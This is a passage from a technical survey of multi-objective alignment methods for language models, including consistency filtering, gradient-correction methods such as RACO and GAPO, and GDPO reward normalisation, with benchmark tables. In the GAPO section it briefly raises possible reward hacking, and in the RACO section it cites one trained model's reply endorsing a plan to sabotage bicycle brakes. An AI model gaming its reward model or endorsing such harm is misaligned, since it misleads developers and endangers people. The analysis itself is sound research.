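Another way to relax the filter is to mix in pairs that narrowly fail it. In the two-objective experiment, a 10% share of such pairs lowered the harmless rate from 84.42% to 82.11% and raised the win rate from 71.13% to 73.04%. At 20%, the harmless rate fell to 75.00%, below that of a baseline that mixed the safety and helpfulness data. Excluding these pairs altogether gave the best average.

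The results changed little when different reward models supplied the scores. Four reward models, two of them trained on data from outside the task, gave harmless rates between 83% and 87% and win rates between 61% and 64% on HelpSteer2. Xu and colleagues argue that the method tolerates noise because it mostly uses the order of two scores, which small errors rarely reverse. Errors are more likely to reverse the order when the two responses are close in quality, and using the order does not correct a bias that all the reward models share. Reversing the training order also made little difference.

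Training Mistral-7B on pairs sampled from Llama-3 gave higher rates than training it on the original data, with harmlessness at 70.19% instead of 50.96% and helpfulness at 80.38% instead of 74.16%. But the safety-trained Mistral had started at 85.76% harmlessness, so it lost more than 15 points even with consistent pairs.

Sampling added a modest amount of time. For 10,000 examples on eight GPUs, sampling took 15 minutes and training took 40, so the two together took 1.38 times as long as training alone. Developers can also reuse the pairs for other models, as in the Mistral test.

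### When deletion is enough

Deleting pairs works better when the disagreement comes from bad labels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, treat conflicts between aspects of response quality mainly as faults in the data. Each pair in their setup has a label for one aspect, and small reward models estimate how the other aspects would judge it. For a pair labelled on aspect $k$, they define the preference divergence as

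$$\mathrm{PD} = -\sum_{j \neq k} \Delta \tilde r_j,$$

where $\Delta \tilde r_j$ is the preferred response's lead on aspect $j$, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive value means that the other aspects, taken together, favour the rejected response. Unlike Reward Consistency, this measure lets a large lead on one aspect make up for a small deficit on another.

They kept the 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative values and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a general chat benchmark, was 21.0%, compared with 15.2% after training on all the pairs and 14.7% after training on a random 30%. Dataset size doesn't explain the gain, since the random subset was equally small. Training on the pairs with the highest divergence made the model worse, which is good evidence that those labels were misleading about overall quality.

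The gain can't all come from removing conflicts. Nearly 30% of UltraFeedback pairs conflict, so a method that keeps only 30% of the pairs must also discard more than half of those without a conflict. A simpler filter, which used one overall reward model to find pairs with reliable labels, reached 19.6%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing clear examples.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports a similar result using a single independent reward model. Removing pairs whose labels conflicted with that model's ranking improved almost every benchmark score for both a Llama and a Qwen model. The original UltraFeedback scores came from GPT-4 and matched human judgements only 59–68% of the time, so many of the removed labels were probably wrong.

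Developers can also correct a wrong label instead of removing the example. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) swaps the labels in a pair when the preferred response contains a hallucination (a fluent but false claim) and the other response is factual. It also gives extra weight to differences in factuality. This settles any conflict between style and truth in favour of truth.

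### How common are real conflicts?

*Conflict-Aware Adaptive Alignment for LLM Hallucination Mitigation* (ICML 2026) keeps conflicting pairs and changes how strongly the policy learns from them. It concerns truthfulness and helpfulness, which can conflict when a model doesn't know the answer to a question. Admitting this is truthful, but a reader may find a confident guess more helpful. The paper finds that the two objectives agree on most examples and conflict only in a small subset, so applying a single trade-off to every example would be wrong for most of them.

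Its method, Conflict-Aware Adaptive Margin Preference Alignment (CAMP), adjusts the preference margin where a conflict appears. A preference loss with a margin has the general form

$$-\log \sigma(m-\gamma),$$

where $m$ is how far the policy has already moved towards the preferred response, as measured in DPO, and $\gamma$ is the target margin. At $m = 0$, the factor that scales the update is 0.50 for a margin of zero, 0.73 for a margin of 1 and 0.27 for a margin of −1. The second reward in MODPO acts as a margin of this kind on every pair. CAMP reserves the adjustment for conflicts, and the paper reports consistent gains in truthfulness on UltraFeedback and hallucination benchmarks, with a favourable trade-off in helpfulness.

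Estimates of how many examples conflict vary widely with the objectives and how researchers count, so the finding that few do may not contradict Xu and colleagues, who found that about 60% of HelpSteer2 pairs fail Reward Consistency. The BeaverTails and HelpSteer figures in the table come from *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*.

| Dataset | Objectives | Basis of the comparison | Pairs in conflict |
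|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 3 to 5 qualities of an answer | Labels in the dataset | 12–18% |
| UltraFeedback | Fine-grained aspects | Ratings in the dataset | Nearly 30% |
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Labels in the dataset | 54% |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Helpfulness labels and a harmlessness reward model | About 60% |

Truthfulness usually contributes to helpfulness, since a false answer is rarely useful, but harmlessness often requires withholding something the user asked for. Based on the objectives alone, we would therefore expect fewer conflicts in the CAMP study.

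The definition also inflates the 60%. Reward Consistency counts every reversal as a conflict, however small the difference in scores, and most requests to an assistant raise no safety issue. When two answers are equally safe, a harmlessness model still gives them slightly different scores, and their order may be nearly random. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on 50% of pairs, so 60% is only modestly higher. Many of the failing pairs probably involve no trade-off that a person would recognise. Similarly, the summarization rewards ranked half the responses in opposite orders without competing in training.

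*Hummer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an older statistic, Alignment Dimension Conflict, that measures conflict across a whole dataset. The paper trained a reward model on all the dataset's objectives, then trained separate copies further on one objective each. The statistic is the average squared drop in accuracy on the other objectives, with improvements counted as zero. If extra helpfulness training lowered accuracy on harmlessness by 10 points, and extra harmlessness training lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 8 points, the value would be (100 + 64)/2 = 82.

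The values were 85 for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 67 for UltraFeedback and 14 for Hummer, a dataset that Wu and colleagues built to reduce conflict. They had GPT-4 propose 37 objectives from a sample of 400 UltraFeedback pairs and condense them into six, including accuracy, conciseness and depth. GPT-4 then scored every pair on all six, and they assigned each pair to the objective with the largest gap between the two answers' scores. A long answer that won on depth and narrowly lost on conciseness would count only as an example of depth. Hummer's low value therefore shows that a reward model can learn the six labels together, but individual pairs may still contain conflicts that would fail Reward Consistency.

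### What the policy no longer sees

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* compared training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. Fewer conflicts led to better trade-offs between the two objectives. At 90%, one of the two methods tested barely improved on the model before alignment. But with fewer conflicts, changing the objectives' weights had less effect on the policy. The paper suggests that the remaining data was less varied, which made it harder to reach a high level on either objective.

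RCS has a similarly narrow range. Lowering the weight on safety from 0.8 to 0.2 reduced the harmless rate only from 97.50% to 93.84% and raised the win rate only from 71.05% to 78.75%. That stability may suit developers who want one reliable default, but it would be a drawback for a service that needs noticeably different behaviour for doctors and children.

In the fever example, the two remaining pairs train the policy to prefer B to both C and D. If the policy has one adjustable number per response, they also make B more likely relative to A, although neither pair compares the two. This happens to favour caution. If the A-B pair were kept, with its opposite labels weighted equally, it would move the odds between A and B back towards those of the reference policy. Deleting the pair removes that effect, so developers who delete it to avoid choosing a weight still change the balance between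 the two responses.

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* rejects deletion because conflicts are so common, and looks for a third response that beats both originals on every objective. The model drafts candidates, criticises them and revises them. Copies of the model, each trained on one objective, then check whether the revisions are better. For A and B, a suitable answer might give exact doses and also list the warning signs. The method raised the average helpfulness and harmlessness rewards on BeaverTails by 2.1 and 3.0 points. It works when the original responses were not good enough. If someone asks for instructions that are dangerous in themselves, there may be no response that is both more helpful than compliance and safer than refusal.

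A policy trained only on compatible pairs would have little direct practice with such requests. The available safety test does not show that this made RCS weaker than its rivals. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, RCS had a harmless rate of 66.50%, far below its 96.34% on AdvBench, but the same sampling method without the consistency test scored 53.50% on WildJailbreak. However, jailbreaks have a clear right answer from the developer's point of view, while a question about medication from someone who may be suicidal is harder because both refusing and answering can do harm.

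A consistency test also protects only the objectives it includes. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2026) found that making a model more truthful can weaken its safety training. A dataset in which truthfulness and helpfulness never conflict could therefore still make a model less safe.

Xu and colleagues suggest keeping some inconsistent pairs for prompts where the conflict is explicit. Those pairs would need labels that mark the response the developers want, since their helpfulness labels would favour A over B even if safety should decide the case.

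## Can each update be corrected so that no objective is harmed?

Developers who keep the conflicting pairs can give each objective its own loss, compute the gradient of each loss separately, and look for an update that lowers every loss at once. Researchers first developed these methods for networks that learn several tasks, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating their distance, and later applied them to language models.

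Suppose a model has two parameters, and its two losses have gradients $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. If $\eta$ is very small, a training step of $-\eta d$ changes loss $i$ by about $-\eta\, g_i \cdot d$. Equal-weight training sets $d$ to the average gradient, $(1.5, 0.5)$. Its dot product with $g_1$ is 6 and with $g_2$ is −1, so the first loss falls and the second rises. The first objective has more effect on the average because its gradient is nearly three times as long.

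### Three ways to correct the step

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) steps along the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

$$\min_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \|\alpha g_1 + (1-\alpha) g_2\|^2.$$

In the example, the average is $(5\alpha - 1,\ 1 - \alpha)$, which is shortest at $\alpha = 3/13$, giving about (0.15, 0.77). This vector has a dot product of about 0.62 with both gradients, so both losses fall at the same rate. If the shortest average has length zero, the model is at a Pareto-critical point and MGDA stops.

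PCGrad, also known as gradient surgery, checks whether two gradients have a negative dot product. If they do, it removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2.$$

Here the dot product is −4, so $g_1' = (4,0) + 2(-1,1) = (2,2)$, which is perpendicular to $g_2$. The same operation turns $g_2$ into $(0,1)$, and the corrected gradients sum to $(2,3)$. With three or more objectives, PCGrad removes conflicts one at a time in random order, and a later removal can bring back a conflict that an earlier one fixed.

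Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) stays close to the average gradient $g_0$. Within a limited distance of it, CAGrad picks the direction with the best result for whichever objective gains least:

$$\max_d \min_i\; g_i \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

With $c = 0.5$, the allowed distance is about 0.79. All of it goes towards $g_2$, which gives (0.94, 1.06).

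The four directions have different lengths, so the table shows how fast each loss falls per unit of distance. It also shows the weights on $g_1$ and $g_2$ that would produce each direction.

| Update | Direction | Equivalent weights | Fall in loss 1 | Fall in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.50, 0.50 | 3.79 | −0.63 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | (0.94, 1.06) | 0.32, 0.68 | 2.66 | 0.08 |
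| PCGrad | (2, 3) | 0.29, 0.71 | 2.22 | 0.28 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.23, 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Each correction protects the second objective by slowing progress on the first, and each is a weighted sum with different weights. Any fixed weight on $g_1$ between 0.20 and 0.33 would lower both losses here, but the methods find suitable weights again at every step.

CAGrad doesn't always find them. In this example, if $c$ is below about 0.45, the allowed distance is too short and the second loss still rises.

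The calculation also assumes a tiny step exactly along the chosen direction, but most language-model training uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. On the first step, this reduces every coordinate to its sign, so all four directions in the table become (1, 1), which lowers the first loss and leaves the second unchanged. Later steps are less extreme because Adam uses running averages, but they can still undo part of a correction.

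### What a correction costs

All three methods need a separate gradient for each objective. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) point out in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that a summed loss needs only one backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient), however many objectives it contains. Most correction methods need one pass per objective and must hold all the gradients in memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each extra gradient takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

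*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) measured how MGDA affects training speed in machine translation. A model trained on a weighted sum ran at 11.5 steps per second, and the same model trained with MGDA ran at 4.8. Choosing MGDA's weights adds little to the slowdown, since it needs only the dot products between gradients.

The methods differ in how much control they give developers. MGDA doesn't let developers weight the objectives, and it converges to whichever Pareto-critical point it reaches. PCGrad adds the corrected gradients equally, but developers could weight them first. With two objectives, the update would still lower both losses to first order for any positive weights. CAGrad gives the most direct control, because developers can replace the plain average gradient with a weighted one and limit how far the corrected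 update departs from it.

### RACO: a correction limited by the user's weights

Chen and colleagues took that route in RACO (Reward-free Alignment for Conflicted Objectives), which they presented at ICML 2026. It uses one DPO loss per objective, so it needs no reward models. Each update has five steps:

1. Compute the loss gradient $g_i$ for each objective.
2. Form the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$ from the user's weights.
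3. Find the mix $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$, with the $p_i$ summing to one, that minimises $G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$. This is CAGrad's search, rewritten with one unknown per objective instead of one per parameter.
4. Clip each coefficient to the user's weight: $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$.
5. Rescale the clipped mix to length $c\,\|g_0\|$, add it to $g_0$, and step against the result.

Without the clipping in step 4, an objective with a small user weight can dominate the correction. But clipping changes only the mix, because step 5 restores the length. If the search puts all the weight on one objective, clipping has no effect. This happens in the two-gradient example, even if the user's weight on the second objective is only 0.2.

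Chen and colleagues illustrate clipping with a toy policy trained on two prompts. The two objectives have opposite labels on both prompts, and the user weights the objectives at 0.05 and 0.95.

| Method | Minor loss | Major loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted training, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Clipped CAGrad, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
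| Weighted training, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Clipped CAGrad, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Only CAGrad without clipping lowers both losses on the first step. The clipped version raises the minor loss by more than ordinary weighted training does. RACO uses clipping to follow the user's weights more closely, so it doesn't guarantee that every objective improves. Ordinary weighted training still reaches the lowest weighted loss after 100 steps.

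### What RACO's theorems establish

The first theorem concerns where training ends up. Write $\mathcal{L}_w$ for the weighted loss, $L_0$ for its value at the start, and $s_T$ for the shortest length that its gradient reaches in $T$ steps. If the gradients change smoothly and the step size $\eta$ is small enough, then

$$s_T^2 \le \frac{2L_0}{\eta T(1-c^2)}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, and the proof shows that any limit point of training is a critical point of $\mathcal{L}_w$. Such a point is also Pareto critical, because a weighted average of the gradients is zero there.

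Ordinary weighted training also converges to critical points of $\mathcal{L}_w$, so the guarantee is no reason to expect RACO to reach a better end point. A large network may have many critical points for the same weights, and the correction might lead to a better one, but the theorem doesn't show that it does. The proof uses only the length of the correction, so it would also hold for a correction of the same length in a random direction. The bound also gets weaker as $c$ grows. At the same step size, it is 1.2 times the bound for plain descent when $c = 0.4$ and 2.8 times when $c = 0.8$.

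The second theorem compares clipped and unclipped CAGrad for two objectives. When clipping changes the direction of the mix, it increases the guaranteed fall in $\mathcal{L}_w$ on that step, because it turns the correction towards $g_0$. In the toy example, the cosine between the correction and $g_0$ rises from −0.46 to 0.98. By this measure the ideal correction would point exactly along $g_0$, which is ordinary weighted training with a longer step, so the theorem gives a good reason to clip CAGrad but no reason to choose CAGrad over weighted training.

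Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs ignore the noise from training on small batches.

### RACO's experiments

The case for RACO therefore depends on how well it works in practice. Chen and colleagues compared it with DPO LW, ordinary training on a weighted sum of DPO losses, and with AMoPO, an adaptive method that also needs no reward models. They trained models with each method at five weightings, with the weight on one objective ranging from 0.2 to 0.8, so readers can compare whole trade-off curves.

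The first task was summarising Reddit posts with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Human labels determined which of two summaries was better, and the shorter one counted as more concise. The two labels disagreed on 60% of the 92,858 examples. RACO had the best trade-off curve for both models. For example, at a quality weight of 0.8, all three methods improved Llama's quality score, but only RACO also improved its conciseness score.

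These scores measure how strongly a policy favours the winning summary in 2,000 held-out pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the quality and conciseness labels are opposite, the two scores for a pair add up to 1 under any policy. Any joint improvement must therefore come from pairs where the shorter summary was also the better one. Reward Consistency would have kept those pairs, so it would be useful to compare RACO with training on those pairs alone.

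A second test used two small judge models, built on GPT-2 and BART, to score new summaries of 2,000 posts for quality and faithfulness. RACO again had the better curve, especially at the most unequal weightings.

The safety experiments used instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, trained on BeaverTails. The dataset's own reward and cost models scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and RACO had the better trade-off for all four models. GPT-5.1 also compared responses under instructions to put harmlessness first. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, RACO's win rates against the two baselines were between 51% and 79%. For Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, they were 46% and 48% at a helpfulness weight of 0.2, 47% and 49% at 0.5, and 55% and 64% at 0.8.

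The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, the size of a red-team set from earlier work on safe RLHF. With so few prompts, a win rate needs to be above about 61% to be clearly better than an even split. Only half of the Qwen3-4B-Instruct results and one of the six Gemma-3-4B-Instruct results exceed that. Some individual answers differed sharply. When a user threatened to break someone's bicycle brakes, the reply from the base Gemma model trained with AMoPO at a helpfulness weight of 0.8 called it a great plan, while the RACO version's reply told the user not to do it.

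In the ablations, clipping helped most when the objectives were weighted 0.8 and 0.2, where the correction would otherwise favour the less important objective. Varying $c$ between 0.35 and 0.45 made little difference on Qwen, but the value chosen for each model ranged from 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction models to 0.8 for the base models. In the two-gradient example, $c = 0.4$ would be too small to protect the second objective.

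### GAPO: changing the lengths of the gradients

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, start from MGDA and object to its equal rates of improvement. If a policy is already safe but not yet helpful, equal progress holds back helpfulness. MGDA also gives the most weight to the shortest gradient, which may belong to an objective with little left to gain. Their method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by a power of its own length,

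$$\tilde g_i = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p},$$

and then finds the shortest average of the rescaled gradients. They prove that the rates of improvement are then in proportion to $\|g_i\|^p$. In the two-gradient example, the first loss falls 2.8 times as fast as the second with $p = 1$, and 8 times as fast with $p = 2$.

With $p = 1$, GAPO's update direction does not change if one objective's loss is multiplied by ten, which is useful when reward scales are arbitrary. For two conflicting gradients, GAPO with $p = 2$ always gives the same direction as PCGrad.

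With two objectives, as in all the paper's experiments, the $p = 1$ version of GAPO in effect weights each objective by the inverse of its gradient's length. The shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length is always their midpoint, so the search always returns equal weights. The appendix gives a slightly different update that applies the weights from the search to the original losses without rescaling. Taken literally, that would be ordinary equal-weight training. The formula may leave out a step, but a run with fixed equal weights would have been a valuable baseline, and the main comparison doesn't include one.

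The abstract claims convergence towards a Pareto-optimal solution, but the theorems show only that each small step improves every objective unless the policy is already Pareto critical. Even this may not hold in the experiments, because the researchers used only the last layer's gradients to save memory. A step that suits both objectives in that layer could still harm one through the other layers.

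They trained Mistral-7B with PPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives average scores on the dataset's test prompts.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
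| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

GAPO improved on MGDA for both objectives, and did so again on prompts from HH-RLHF. Safe RLHF is a weaker comparison because it treats safety as a threshold. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already nearly met that threshold, so Safe RLHF's objective did little to encourage further safety improvements. Fast RL, which adjusts reward weights during training, came closer to GAPO.

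The reward models that scored this test were also used in training, so part of the gain could be reward hacking. As a separate check, GPT-4o compared each policy with the starting model, judging helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 83 red-team prompts. GAPO with $p = 1$ beat Safe RLHF and was competitive with both single-objective policies. It also did much better than $p = 2$, although the reward models had rated the two similarly.

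A variant called P-GAPO drops the search for a shared direction. It multiplies each unit-length gradient by the user's weight for that objective and adds the results. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this raises the second loss in the two-gradient example. In Li and colleagues' comparison with training on a weighted sum of rewards, P-GAPO usually did better at helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8.

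### Putting base requirements first

MGDA and PCGrad treat the objectives as equals. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks them, for a system that identifies and explains technical terms on shopping pages. Accuracy and completeness are base requirements, while clicks and likes are user preferences. The paper's method, MMPO, starts with the base gradients and removes the component along them from each preference gradient. If $g_1$ is the base gradient, $g_2 = (-1,1)$ becomes $(0,1)$, which no longer interferes with $g_1$.

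The paper's update instead takes the original sum of the gradients, expresses it in the new perpendicular directions and adds the parts back together. This returns the same sum, (3, 1) in the example, so the conflict remains. A later step changes the update by limiting how far it can go in each direction. The limits come from gradients computed on prompts with added instructions to be complete, accurate and thorough.

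The ablation fits this reading. Separating the gradients raised completeness from 59.6% to 63.6% but lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 61.2%. The limits alone raised completeness to 90.2% and accuracy to 72.8%, and both changes together raised them to 93.4% and 74.6%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the GRPO baseline reached about 84% completeness in the main comparison but only 60% in the ablation. The only other trained baseline was GDPO, so the tests don't compare MMPO with another gradient correction. In a live trial, sales from clicks on the terms rose by 5%, but the new model replaced DeepSeek-V3, a different model, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the training method.

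### Does correction beat a well-tuned weighted sum?

Older research on multi-task networks gives reason for caution. Kurin and colleagues tested MGDA, PCGrad and several similar methods on image classification and reinforcement learning. None consistently beat an unweighted sum of losses when training on that sum included standard protections against overfitting. On a two-digit recognition task, for instance, the confidence intervals from ten runs overlapped. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the corrections mostly work by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do. They also found that several earlier papers had reported results on validation data, where overfitting is harder to spot.

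Xin and colleagues tuned the weights as well. They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, and plotted the resulting trade-off curve. MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods all matched this curve but did not improve on it. In most runs, the weights the methods chose hardly changed during training, so in practice they behaved like fixed weights.

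When Romanian replaced Chinese, a fixed mix of about 30% and 70% beat all the correction methods on both languages. Romanian had only about 610,000 training examples, against nearly 41 million for French, and the correction methods weighted the two languages nearly equally, which suited Romanian badly. This is some evidence against the idea that corrections help by preventing overfitting.

Xin and colleagues also show how comparisons between methods can be unfair. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. When such a grid was shifted, the standard deviation of the best result was six to seven times as large as when the random seed was changed. A new method can therefore appear to win clearly over several seeds only because the grid happened to suit it. The extra computation could also go to a larger model. One with four times as many layers, trained on a weighted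 sum, ran slightly faster than the small model with MGDA and did better on both languages.

One reply is that weighted sums can't reach every Pareto-optimal point, and Li and colleagues cite a 2023 theoretical paper by Hu and colleagues to support this. Xin and colleagues prove that weighted sums can reach every such point when the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), but the losses of real networks are not convex in their parameters. This reply is weaker for language models than it first appears, because a policy can mix responses, and DPO losses are convex when each response has its own free parameter. Any advantage over weighted sums would have to come from the limits of a real network, and the experiments with language models do not isolate that effect.

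The older studies' results also may not hold for preference training. Those studies used much smaller networks on tasks with separate correct answers, whereas two preference losses can require opposite changes to the same response. Neither study included CAGrad, the method RACO is based on. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that a correction could be useful without beating the best weights if it reliably found a good balance with little tuning. A developer would then not have to train a separate model for every weighting, although RACO and P-GAPO still need a run for each set of user weights.

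The language-model papers did not tune their baselines to the standard that Xin and colleagues recommend. Chen and colleagues compared full curves at matching weights, which meets part of the criticism. But they searched for a good $c$ for each model family, mostly used default DPO settings otherwise, and report no similar search for DPO LW or AMoPO. Li and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for all methods. This treats the methods equally, but rescaling a gradient changes the effective step size, so settings that suit GAPO may not suit the others. Mao and colleagues report no separate tuning for GRPO or GDPO. None of the three papers reports giving a weighted baseline extra training to match the compute needed for separate gradients.

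## Can reward weights be adjusted during training?

Gradient corrections effectively reweight the objectives at every step, but they require a separate gradient for each objective. Another group of methods uses less compute by changing how reward scores combine into an advantage, before any gradient is computed. A GRPO run already produces the scores, so these methods usually add only a few averages and standard deviations.

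These methods respond to three problems. In a scale problem, one reward outweighs another only because its values vary more. In a redundancy problem, two rewards measure nearly the same thing, so adding them counts it twice. In a true conflict, the responses that score best on one reward score worse on the other. Changing how the rewards are combined can fix the scale and remove the double counting, but resolving a true conflict also requires deciding which goal matters more.

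### What GRPO loses by adding first

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO loses information because it adds a response's rewards together before normalising them. Suppose there are two responses per prompt and two rewards worth one point each. On one prompt, the better response earns one reward and the other earns neither. On a second prompt, the better response earns both.

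| Better response earns | Totals | GRPO | GRPO without division | GDPO, before batch step | GDPO, after batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.50, 0.50 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.55, 0.55 |
| Both rewards | 0, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.00, 1.00 | −1.41, 1.41 | −1.10, 1.10 |

The standard deviation is twice as large on the second prompt, so dividing by it cancels the difference between the two prompts. Liu and colleagues argue that earning both rewards should produce a stronger update than earning one. That is reasonable if the rewards are for separate achievements, but if a format check passes whenever the answer is correct, the second point doesn't reflect any further achievement.

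In larger groups, a response's GRPO advantage may also not reflect which rewards it earned. In *BalCapRLa*, an Apple paper on image captions, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that if the competing responses stay the same, a response's advantage depends only on its total reward. With equal weights, a caption that scores 0.9 for precision and 0.3 for coverage gets the same advantage as one with the scores reversed. This is reasonable if a point on one reward is worth a point on the other, as equal weights assume, but it is a mistake if the two rewards have no common scale.

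### How GDPO changes the order

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalises each reward within the group before adding. For response $j$ and reward $k$ with weight $w_k$, it computes

$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A^{(j)}=\sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}, \qquad \hat A^{(j)} = \frac{A^{(j)}-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\epsilon}.$$

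On the second prompt in the table, each reward contributes 0.71 to the better response, for a total of 1.41. The last formula normalises over all responses to all prompts in the batch. Each group already averages zero, so this step mainly divides every advantage by the same number. It keeps the two-to-one ratio between the prompts and stops updates from growing as developers add rewards. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

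GDPO can also give different advantages to responses with equal total rewards. Suppose two of four responses earn only the first reward, one earns only the second, and one earns neither. GRPO gives each of the three successful responses an advantage of 0.50. Before the batch step, GDPO gives 0.37 to the two that earned the first reward and 0.63 to the one that earned the second, because the second reward was rarer in the group.

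GDPO solves the scale problem, since multiplying a reward by ten no longer changes the advantages. But it can lose the size of the gap between scores. With two responses and one reward, scores of 0 and 0.01 give the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1. Suppose the only two responses are A and B from the fever table. Each scores higher on one objective, so with equal weights their advantages cancel exactly, even though B's lead on safety is larger than A's lead on helpfulness.

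One of the paper's examples shows the same cancellation. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no update. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites, although Liu and colleagues write that they would be non-zero. GDPO therefore can't settle a true conflict between equally weighted rewards.

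### What GDPO achieved

The clearest test of the scale problem is tool calling, where a model chooses a function and fills in its arguments. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models five times with each method and tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9%. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy on the smaller model, but its rate of correct formatting was 0%.

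On math problems, the model received one reward for a correct answer and another for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results on AIME, a set of hard competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained, GRPO, GDPO | Responses over the limit: untrained, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
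| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

Training lowered accuracy in all six cases, so brevity and correctness conflict on hard problems. GDPO made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten comparisons, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one, and it had fewer over-long responses in all fifteen. On coding problems with two rewards, GDPO's pass rates were 1 to 3 points higher than GRPO's on all four test sets. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer over-long responses.

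Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing the weights had the effect developers would expect. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length for DeepSeek-R1-7B. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of over-long AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 points under either method. It clearly rose only at 0.25. The length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward, and changing its weight has little effect once nearly every response in a group meets the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers made the effect of the weights more predictable.

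Later comparisons of GDPO with GRPO are less consistent. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that GDPO scored higher than GRPO on a newer version of the tool-calling benchmark at 1.5 billion parameters (33.8% against 32.6%) but lower at 3 billion (35.6% against 36.3%). *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju, 2026) found almost no difference in training reward when there were two rewards, but a clear gain for GDPO when there were three.

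### Correlated rewards and whitening

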